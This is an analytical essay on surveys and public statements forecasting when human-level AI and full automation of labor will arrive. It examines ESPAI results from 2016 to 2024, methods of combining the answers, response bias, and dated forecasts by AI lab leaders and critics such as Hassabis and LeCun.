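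Grace and colleagues took Walsh's results as support for their own because the experts' medians were close to 2057, and they called his question "almost identical" to theirs. But his milestone was much easier to reach and should have produced earlier dates, so the agreement supports their results less than it appears to.

Walsh's survey also helps with the FAOL puzzle. Before giving a date for HLMI, his respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. On average, the AI experts judged 31 to be at risk, the robotics experts 29 and the non-experts 36.5. The experts' HLMI dates were still well under a century away, so considering a long list of occupations is not enough to produce dates as late as those for FAOL. Those dates may be later because FAOL requires automating every job, which Walsh's definition of HLMI didn't.

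Walsh reports that in March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of a leading AI association when they expected AI to reach the much higher bar of superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% thought it would take longer, and 25% said it would never happen. At least 92.5% therefore put it after 2030 or ruled it out.

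### The share of tasks that AI could do

A forecast of when AI will be able to do everything depends on the hardest remaining task. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do smaller shares of the work people are paid to do. They approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences and received 164 complete responses. Of these, 119 came from ICML and IJCAI, two large mainstream conferences, and 45 came from HLAI, a gathering on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference.

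The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%, so the medians don't reflect much agreement.

Respondents then estimated when AI would do 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks at least as well as a typical person. For 90% and 99%, they gave separate dates for a collection of specialised systems and for a single, broadly capable system.

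| Share of tasks | Type of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Estimated chance after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many systems | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years | 46% |
| 90% | Many systems | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 85% |
| 90% | One system | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years | more than 90% |
| 99% | Many systems | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years | more than 90% |
| 99% | One system | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | more than 90% |

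The median forecast was that specialised systems would take 25 years to handle 90% of tasks and 50 years to handle 99%. Gruetzemacher's team defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. The typical respondent thought the abilities needed for this were slightly more likely than not to exist by 2030, but the team didn't ask when anyone would use them to replace workers.

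The 50-year date for 99% of tasks is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 survey, in which people who named years gave a median of 40 years for HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to do 100% of tasks better and more cheaply than people. The surveys had different respondents and were two years apart, but another possible reason is that many of the 2016 respondents didn't take "every task" literally. If so, the gap between HLMI and FAOL could exist partly because the HLMI dates were too early for the definition, and not only because the FAOL dates were too late.

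HLAI attendees put the 90% and 99% milestones about half as far away as attendees of the other conferences did, and were more certain of their dates. This fits the earlier pattern of AGI researchers expecting faster progress.

Two other results give reason for caution. Fifteen respondents gave a date more than 5,000 years away for at least one milestone. The researchers interpreted these answers as "never" and left them out of the calculations, but including them would make some of the medians later. Respondents also estimated the chances of a few near-term events, such as the arrival of highly automated cars. Of the 157 respondents whom the researchers counted as experts, 41 gave at least one event a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which is rarely justified in a forecast.

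### The 2019 survey and its repeat respondents

Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, mostly in the autumn of 2019. They received 524 responses (20%) and used 296 of them in the forecasting analysis, excluding people who skipped the relevant questions or gave unusable answers.

"Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers", which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2060.

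They also changed how they combined the forecasts. They still fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then drew a single curve using the median shape value and the median scale value. Extreme forecasts have less influence on this curve than on an average of everyone's probabilities, and there is some evidence that it is more accurate. But it rises more steeply, so it leaves less probability for very early and very late dates. Applying this method to the 2016 answers moves the median only from 2061 to 2058.

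Zhang's team compared 2058 with 2060 and concluded that opinion had been stable. But the 2019 milestone was considerably easier than HLMI and should have had an earlier date, so the two dates aren't quite comparable. Either researchers had become more pessimistic, or they weren't paying much attention to the definition.

The team also asked the 352 people who had answered in 2016 about HLMI again, using the original wording, and could match the answers of 49 people across the two surveys. This group's median moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Separate tests found a significant shift among those who gave probabilities ($p=0.03$) but not among those who named years ($p=0.86$). With so few people and such different results for the two groups, the 14-year change is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

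By contrast, the new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 more specific milestones, even though the 2019 question was stricter and required someone to have achieved the milestone publicly. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Yet Zhang's team found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for these milestones and their dates for human-level AI.

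## Surveys of AI researchers, 2022 to 2025

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI researchers' median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved for six years, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in the summer of 2022. It then fell to 2047 in October 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The probability they gave to HLMI arriving after 2030 changed much less, from roughly 84% in 2016 to roughly 79% in 2024.

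### The three later rounds

AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't explain the shift to earlier dates. The 2022 round, like the 2016 one, went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The next two rounds added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
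|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October | December |
| Invitations | about 4,300 | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Number analysed | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 | – |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | – | 2037 | – |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The number of invitations in 2022, about 4,300, is inferred from 738 replies and a response rate of about 17% after several reminders. AI Impacts gives that rate in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

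The 2022 median for HLMI appears in print as both 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts first reported 2059, and Grace and colleagues got 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. Some later accounts still use 2059.

AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that the survey team then removed almost a quarter of the replies because it had invited those people by mistake. Portfolio gives the 50% dates but no 10% dates, so any estimate of the early tail needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

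Each date is also based on answers from only some of the respondents, because the survey randomly assigned them different questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL).

### How the dates moved

The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among the respondents who named years and found a p-value of 0.0001. The wider sample doesn't explain it either, since respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from NeurIPS and ICML. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and Google and Anthropic released chatbots of their own. However, the survey didn't ask people why they had changed their minds, and most of the 2023 respondents hadn't taken part in 2022.

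The FAOL median fell by 48 years over the same period, a much larger drop in years but about the same in proportion to the wait from each survey to its 50% date.

| Years from survey to 50% chance | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| FAOL | 142 | 93 | 74 |
| FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The waits for HLMI and FAOL both shrank by a little over a third between 2022 and 2023, and by another fifth to a quarter by the end of 2024. The gap between the two medians narrowed from 104 years to 56, but the FAOL wait stayed about four times as long as the HLMI wait, so the narrower gap doesn't show that researchers had started to treat the two questions as one. The cause of the difference, whether the preceding questions about particular jobs or something about jobs themselves, seems to multiply the wait rather than add a fixed number of years.

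The survey also asked about narrower tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the 50% date came forward by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023, moving earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates couldn't have come forward by 13 years, as the HLMI date did. A task that was ten years away in mid-2022 and came forward by one year would have been just under eight years away in October 2023, which shortens the wait by about 22%. The wait for HLMI shortened by a larger percentage, but not vastly more.

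In 2023 only six of 39 tasks had a 50% date more than ten years away. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house in 17 years, to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal in 22. The HLMI date was 24 years away, only two years after the theorems. This fits the definition better than the FAOL date does. If AI can do the last few hard tasks in the 2040s, little would remain to delay "every task" for another 70 years.

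Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer rounds, even though the HLMI date was now earlier. The survey's design may explain part of this. Grace and colleagues kept every old task on the list, including any that AI might already be able to do. Nobody can forecast a date in the past, so once AI can do a task, its forecast date moves later with each new survey.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third, indirect way. They asked each respondent how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This method assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said that progress in their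 area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been slower. On the other hand, human-level performance in one area of AI is easier to reach than human-level performance at everything.

### The chance left for after 2030

The published curve for 2023 reaches a 10% chance of HLMI in 2027 and, according to AI Impacts, 20% in 2031. Interpolating between these points gives about an 18% chance of HLMI by 2030 and an 82% chance that it arrives later or never.

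For 2024 only the median is available. The simplest assumption is that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If $m$ is the number of years from the survey to the 50% date, the chance of arrival within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=1-2^{-t/m}$$

With $m=24$, this curve gives 11% by 2027 and 21% by 2031, close to the 10% and 20% in the published 2023 results, so it is a decent guide to the years before 2030. It fits the late tail poorly, reaching 80% in 2079, whereas the published curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110.

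With the 2024 median, $m=18$ and the chance by the end of 2030 is $1-2^{-6/18}$, or about 21%. Shrinking the 2023 curve to match this median gives nearly the same result, 20%. The 2023 curve reached 20% a third of the way to its median, and a third of 18 years is six years, the time from the end of 2024 to the end of 2030.

| Survey | HLMI by 2030 | HLMI after 2030 or never | FAOL after 2030 or never |
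|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16% | 84% | more than 90% |
| 2022 | 11% | 89% | about 96% |
| 2023 | 18% | 82% | about 95% |
| 2024 | 21% | 79% | about 94% |

The 2022 figure for HLMI is a linear interpolation between its 10% and 50% dates, like the 2016 figure. The last three figures for FAOL come from the formula, which also fits the 2023 FAOL curve well. It gives a 9.9% chance by 2037, compared with 10% in the survey.

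The median date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, but the estimated chance of arrival by 2030 rose by only about five percentage points. The rise was small mostly because the time left until 2030 fell from 14 years to six, even as researchers came to expect much faster progress. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved later, from 2025 in the first survey to 2029 in 2022, before coming forward to 2027 in 2023.

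The wording of the survey question affects these estimates of the chance of HLMI by 2030 more than eight years of AI progress did. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years produced a combined 50% date 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who named years. The formula turns these into a 13% and a 25% chance of HLMI by 2030, leaving 87% and 75% for later. Even the 34-year forecast was sooner than the combined forecast of 2022, so the change of opinion since then shifted the median more than the wording did, though it did not shift the chance by 2030 more.

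### How far individuals disagreed

Respondents disagreed widely, which a combined curve does not show. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, published the raw answers. In the table below, 15% of respondents gave the answer in the "early" column or an earlier one, and 15% gave the answer in the "late" column or a later one.

| HLMI question in 2023 | Early | Median | Late |
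|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 75% | 30% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 95% | 50% | 10% |

Among the people who named years, about 15% thought HLMI was at least as likely as not to arrive within seven years of October 2023, or by October 2030. Most of the rest had a personal median after 2030. The typical member of this group gave a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2043, which works out to about 15% by 2030. The typical member of the other group gave a 10% chance by 2033, and so at most 10% by 2030. At least 15% of that group gave no chance of HLMI within ten years.

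Both typical respondents therefore gave arrival by 2030 a lower probability than the 18% on the combined curve. As in 2016, a minority who gave very early dates pulled the curve up.

Respondents were more sharply divided on FAOL than on HLMI. The median estimate of its chance within ten years was 0%, and even the estimate at the early end was only 10%. Adamczewski found that by 2080 to 2100 the fitted curves fall into two clusters, with many respondents close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so an average near 50% describes hardly anyone's view. HLMI forecasts also vary widely, but they don't form two clusters.

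Respondents seem to have been only partly aware of how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot". Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### Other ways of combining the answers

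Adamczewski tested how much the published dates depended on choices Grace and colleagues made after collecting the answers. He varied how a curve was fitted to each person's answers, how the curves were combined, and whether HLMI and FAOL were analyzed separately.

The curve-fitting mattered least, although the gamma curves sometimes badly misrepresented individuals' answers. When a gamma curve couldn't pass through all three of a person's answers, the fitting method tended to match two and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The method gives an error of a few percentage points the same weight everywhere, even though going from 95% to 100% turns a probable event into a certain one. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with a more flexible curve that always passes through all three points, and the combined dates barely changed. It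 seems that most of the original fits were good enough and that the bad ones didn't all err in the same direction.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years that people name doesn't work well, because a few respondents name extremely distant ones. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The published analysis avoids this problem by averaging probabilities, but how extreme a low probability is then has little effect on the result. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, which average to 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, which is ten times lower, the average only falls to 5.05%.

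Many forecasting researchers prefer to average the odds, multiplying them together and taking the $n$-th root:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability from person $i$ and $\hat p$ is the combined probability. In the example, the combined figure falls from 3.2% to 1.0% when the first forecaster becomes more sceptical. A single answer of 0% makes the combined result 0%, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. The formula therefore works only if the analyst first limits extreme answers, for instance by counting everything under 1% as 1%. Adamczewski tried several such limits and found that the published averages behave roughly as if every answer below 10% were 10% and every answer above 90% were 90%. He thinks this is too severe, given that the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. A looser limit would presumably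 lower the estimated chance of HLMI by 2030, because low answers are common for the near future.

In the end he used the median respondent's probability at each date and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Combined forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
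| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the published method puts the FAOL median at 2110 instead of 2116.)

The combined forecast looks much more certain than either of the originals, although nobody's opinion has become more certain. Taking the median removes the influence of the minority who expect AI very soon, so the curve starts later, and of the minority who put automation centuries away, so it finishes earlier.

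Adding FAOL and taking the median together produce the 17-year difference between 2031 and 2048. Averaging the two published curves, without taking the median, roughly separates the two effects. The chance of HLMI by 2037 is about 31%, interpolated between published points, and the chance of FAOL is 10%, for an average of about 20%. Adding FAOL therefore accounts for about six years of the difference, and taking the median accounts for the other eleven.

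Adamczewski's combined curve implies about a 6% chance of arrival by 2030, assuming a straight line from zero in late 2023 to 20% in 2048, which leaves about 94% for later. If FAOL and HLMI still count equally but the average is used instead of the median, about 88% is left for later. Counting both helps to correct the lopsided way in which people cite the survey. In his brief check of 20 articles, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only HLMI. The case for the median is weaker, since Adamczewski rates his confidence that it improves on the average as "very low". He chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one takes the middle probability at each date or the middle date at each probability.

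He has a stronger case when he asks people to report more than one number. His combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for that year. Readers can't see that spread if they are given only "50% by 2073".

### Who answered and who didn't

At least 83% of the people invited to each of these rounds didn't answer. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) called the 15% response rate for 2023 a reason for scepticism. The reader argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

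Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or even good for such a large survey. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fell as invitation lists grew, to an expected rate of about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruiting methods got 4%. The response rate was therefore not unusually low for a survey of this kind, but the people who replied still may not have been typical. The 2024 response rate was lower than 15%.

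How people behaved once they opened the survey is better evidence of whether its content put them off. In 2023, only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, and the average question got an answer from 96% of those who saw it. These figures suggest that the questions put off few of the people who saw them, and the invitation didn't mention risk.

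The invitation email described the topic as "the future of AI progress". This is vague about extinction, the subject of most of the criticism, but it fairly describes a survey about timelines. A researcher who finds such forecasts silly could have deleted the email after reading that description, and one who expects AGI soon could have been keen to reply. Grace's strongest check also concerns extinction. She shows that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else, but this isn't direct evidence about their dates.

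About 15% of the respondents who named years in 2023 put their 50% date by 2030. If researchers with such early dates were twice as likely to reply as others, their true share would be about 8%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be about 26%. Either bias in who replied would noticeably change the combined forecast, but most researchers would still have a 50% date after 2030.

The biases that AI Impacts could measure were smaller. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, but they made up around a tenth of the people invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did. Even if they were 40% of everyone invited, correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined forecast less than a year earlier.

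In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they were declining. Of the nearly 20,000 people invited, twelve used it, and two of those gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting to help the campaign to slow AI down. Twelve responses are too few to show how common such reasons are. Grace takes them as a hint that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents decline because of their views, though she doubts the true figure is that high.

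According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These researchers work with systems that others haven't seen, and their absence probably makes the forecast dates later.

Adding company researchers in proportion to their numbers might not change the combined forecast much. Suppose, with invented figures, that they make up 2% of respondents but should make up 10%, and that they give HLMI a 50% chance by 2030 while everyone else gives it 20%. Correcting the sample raises the combined chance from 20.6% to 23%. A reader who thinks company researchers are better informed would want to give their answers extra weight, which no change to the sampling can do. A reader who thinks they are overexcited about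 their own products would want to give their answers less weight. ESPAI weights every author equally, which favors neither view.

### Reading the 2024 answers in 2026

The newest answers will be two years old in December 2026, and they were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. This delay matters more than it would have in the 2010s, because the HLMI median barely changed between 2016 and 2022 but then changed by 13 years in the 16 months after the summer of 2022.

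If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the forecast should change even without a new survey, because the probability respondents gave to 2025 and 2026 no longer applies. Assuming a constant yearly chance and a median wait of 18 years, the probability of arrival in the four years to the end of 2030 would be $1-2^{-4/18}$, or about 14%. The probability of arrival after 2030 would therefore rise from 79% to 86%.

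Researchers have presumably changed their minds as well, probably towards earlier dates if the last two rounds are any guide. The median moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. If it had kept moving five years earlier each year, it would be 2032 by the end of 2026, and the same curve would give a 37% chance of HLMI by 2030 and 63% for later. There is no particular reason to expect such a steady trend, and the second drop was already much smaller than the first. The calculation is useful only as a rough stress test, which shows that opinion would have had to move even faster for the typical ESPAI respondent to think HLMI more likely than not by 2030.

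### The AAAI survey of March 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society that runs one of the conferences in ESPAI's sample, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people. About 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The question was about a method, so no answer to it implies a date, although some readers have treated the result as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher who ticked "very unlikely" could expect the missing idea within three years or not until the 2080s. Another could tick "likely" and think that the necessary computing power won't exist until 2045.

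A forecaster could still use the AAAI panel's survey by supplying the missing estimates. Suppose the forecaster gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough, and AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if it is. That contributes 12 percentage points to the overall chance of AGI by 2030. If scaling isn't enough, the timing depends on how quickly new ideas arrive. A 2% chance of AGI by 2030 in that case brings the total to about 14%, and a 30% chance brings it to 36%. The survey's respondents gave an opinion on whether scaling would be enough, but not on the chance of AGI by 2030 in either case.

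It also isn't clear what they counted as a current approach. They may have meant only training ever-larger models on more text, or they may have included whatever AI companies are doing at any given time, such as training models to reason at length or letting them use software tools. Under the second reading, a method that seems new in 2025 could be a "current approach" by 2027, so whether a respondent was right could depend on when somebody checks.

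Some researchers expect AGI soon even though they doubt that present methods are enough to reach it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 66% thought that AGI existed already or would arrive within five years and 52% thought that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have believed both.

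## What company leaders and laboratory researchers have said since 2023

Academic surveys probably reach too few researchers at the leading AI companies, but the heads of those companies give their own dates in essays and interviews. Most of these dates fall before 2030. The well-known researchers who disagree mostly expect AGI in the 2030s or later, or doubt that present methods will ever lead to it. Unlike survey respondents, these leaders and researchers choose what to forecast, and few of them give a probability.

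### The dates

Several of the statements below come from interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He spoke to Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in 2023, and to Andrej Karpathy, Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton in the autumn of 2025. Karpathy and Sutskever helped to start OpenAI. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his 2024 forecast in the essay *The Intelligence Age*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The table describes each milestone roughly as the speaker did and converts most "years from now" into calendar years.

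| Date | Speaker | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 |
| Summer 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | AI at or above human level | 2028 to 2043 |
| October 2023 | Shane Legg | AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk (xAI) | AI smarter than the smartest person | 2025 or 2026 |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer |
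| October 2024 | Dario Amodei | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, perhaps much later |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| September 2025 | Richard Sutton | None stated | No date; language models are the wrong route |
| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | AI that can work like an employee | About a decade |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
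| November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2031 to 2036 |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any person | 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| February 2026 | Sam Altman | Early versions of superintelligence | Within a few years |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | AI that trains its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
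| Mid-2026 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2029 to 2031 |
| Mid-2026 | Gary Marcus | AGI as Hassabis defined it in January | Not this decade |
| September 2026 | Yann LeCun | AI more intelligent than people | Probably, but not before September 2029 |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. When Altman announced it, he said the company might totally fail to meet it, and a company can sensibly aim for a date it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of meeting.

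Only Legg and Clark give a probability for a particular year, and both leave a fair amount for after 2030. In late 2025, Legg repeated his forecast of 50% by 2028. If the yearly chance is constant from then on, his forecast implies about 31% for after 2030. The same assumption gives about 20% for Clark, who puts 60% on his milestone arriving by the end of 2028. That 20% is probably too low, because Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that if the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the current approach has some fundamental deficiency and people will have to invent a way past it. On that view, most of his remaining 40% belongs well after 2028, and his figure for after 2030 is between 20% and 40%.

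Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with LeCun. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and Bengio had thought it was decades or centuries away. In 2023 both changed their estimates to 5 to 20 years, though Hinton said he didn't have much confidence in his. Hinton was still saying 5 to 20 years in August 2025. Taken literally, that meant 2030 to 2045, two years later than his original range, although he probably didn't intend to push his forecast back. Sutskever also said 5 to 20 years a few months afterwards, which covers nearly the same period.

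### Hassabis's three forecasts of 2026

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shifted his forecast more in 2026 than anyone else in the table. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he put AGI 5 to 10 years away. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said there that current systems were "nowhere near" it. A few months later he told an audience at Stanford to expect it around 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus (2026) compared the two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and agreed with the first. In October Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026).

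Between January and October, the late end of his range moved from 2036 to 2031 and then to 2029. His entire range was after 2030 in January but before 2030 by October.

Hassabis probably changed his mind about when AGI will arrive and mostly kept his definition of it. In January he asked for a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and he also required physical skill. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the October version as human-level cognition "across a broad range of abilities", which sounds easier but may only be a reporter's summary. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI in October, and the name suggests the same kind of discovery that he had asked for in January.

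### Disagreements that come from definitions

Some of the conflicts in the table shrink or vanish when both people have to forecast the same thing.

| Forecasts | Apparent conflict | With matching milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (late 2025) and Hassabis (January 2026) | AGI has more or less passed; AGI is 5 to 10 years away | Mostly disappears |
| Clark (May 2026) and LeCun (September 2026) | AI will probably build its successor by 2028; language models are not a viable path | Partly disappears |
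| Hassabis (October 2026) and LeCun (September 2026) | 2028 or 2029; not before September 2029 | Mostly disappears |
| Amodei and LeCun (June 2026) | A "country of geniuses in a data center" may be close; not in 2027 | Remains |
| Musk (January 2026) and LeCun (September 2026) | By 2027; not before September 2029 | Remains |

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone could agree that the industry had "whooshed by" AGI and was now heading for superintelligence. Hassabis replied "absolutely not", and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. The two men were looking at much the same systems and did not necessarily disagree about what those systems could do. Existing models arguably met Altman's standard for AGI, but Hassabis's standard requires an AI comparable to Einstein.

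In the third pair, Hassabis forecasts AI that matches people, while LeCun forecasts AI that exceeds them. Both forecasts would be right if a system matched people in early 2029 and exceeded them in 2030.

LeCun also objects to the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence isn't general. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes him as saying that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't understand. He still expects machines to surpass people eventually, so a headline that he "doesn't believe in AGI" can mislead.

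LeCun and Clark partly agree. LeCun accepts that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where much of the reasoning is done in language, and Clark's milestone is mostly about code. If a model trained its own successor without human help in 2028, while no robot could yet do what a cat can, Clark's forecast would have come true without contradicting LeCun's main claim. They would still disagree about what happens next, because Clark expects such a system to improve the technology quickly and LeCun thinks a better language model would still have the limits of a language model.

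### Whether present methods are enough

Yann LeCun makes the most detailed case that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can't reach human-level intelligence. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which works on an alternative to them.

An LLM learns mainly by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. LeCun thinks this works because a language has a limited stock of words, so the model can give each possible continuation a probability. The next second of a video could unfold in a practically unlimited number of ways, and most of the detail in them is noise. He concludes that the method fails for the physical world, and that a system must be able to predict the effects of its actions to plan them.

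LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen rather than every detail. Shown a glass sliding towards the edge of a table, it should predict that the glass will fall and break, without calculating where each splinter will land. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) describes his version, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), as building an internal representation of its surroundings.

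LeCun supports this by comparing all the public text on the internet, about $10^{14}$ bytes, with what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, which he says is roughly the same amount. For a child who is awake 12 hours a day, or about 63 million seconds in total, that assumes about 1.6 megabytes of visual data a second. The rate isn't absurd, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, whereas writers have already condensed their experience. Children who are born blind also grow up to be intelligent. LeCun's conclusion that training "only on text" won't be enough doesn't apply directly to companies that also train their models on images, sound and video.

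The usual reply to the rest of his case is that training a model to predict the next word doesn't restrict what it may learn in order to do so. To predict the last line of a proof reliably, for example, a model has to follow the proof. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the potential of the existing architecture in a public debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. But the usual reply shows only that a model could learn how the world works from prediction, and gives little indication of how much data and computing power that would take.

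LeCun has not always dismissed LLMs equally strongly. In February 2026 he called them a dead end. In June, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", which implies a very different date for advanced AI than a dead end does. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said LLMs were not a viable path.

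LeCun's dates are also hard to pin down. Asked at a summit in India in February 2026 whether superintelligence would come in the near term, he answered "possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He was 65 and apparently meant his lifetime. In September 2026 he thought that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not in the next three years. The two answers are compatible, since the second only rules out the period before September 2029. Neither includes a probability for 2030, and "not within three years" doesn't mean "in about four".

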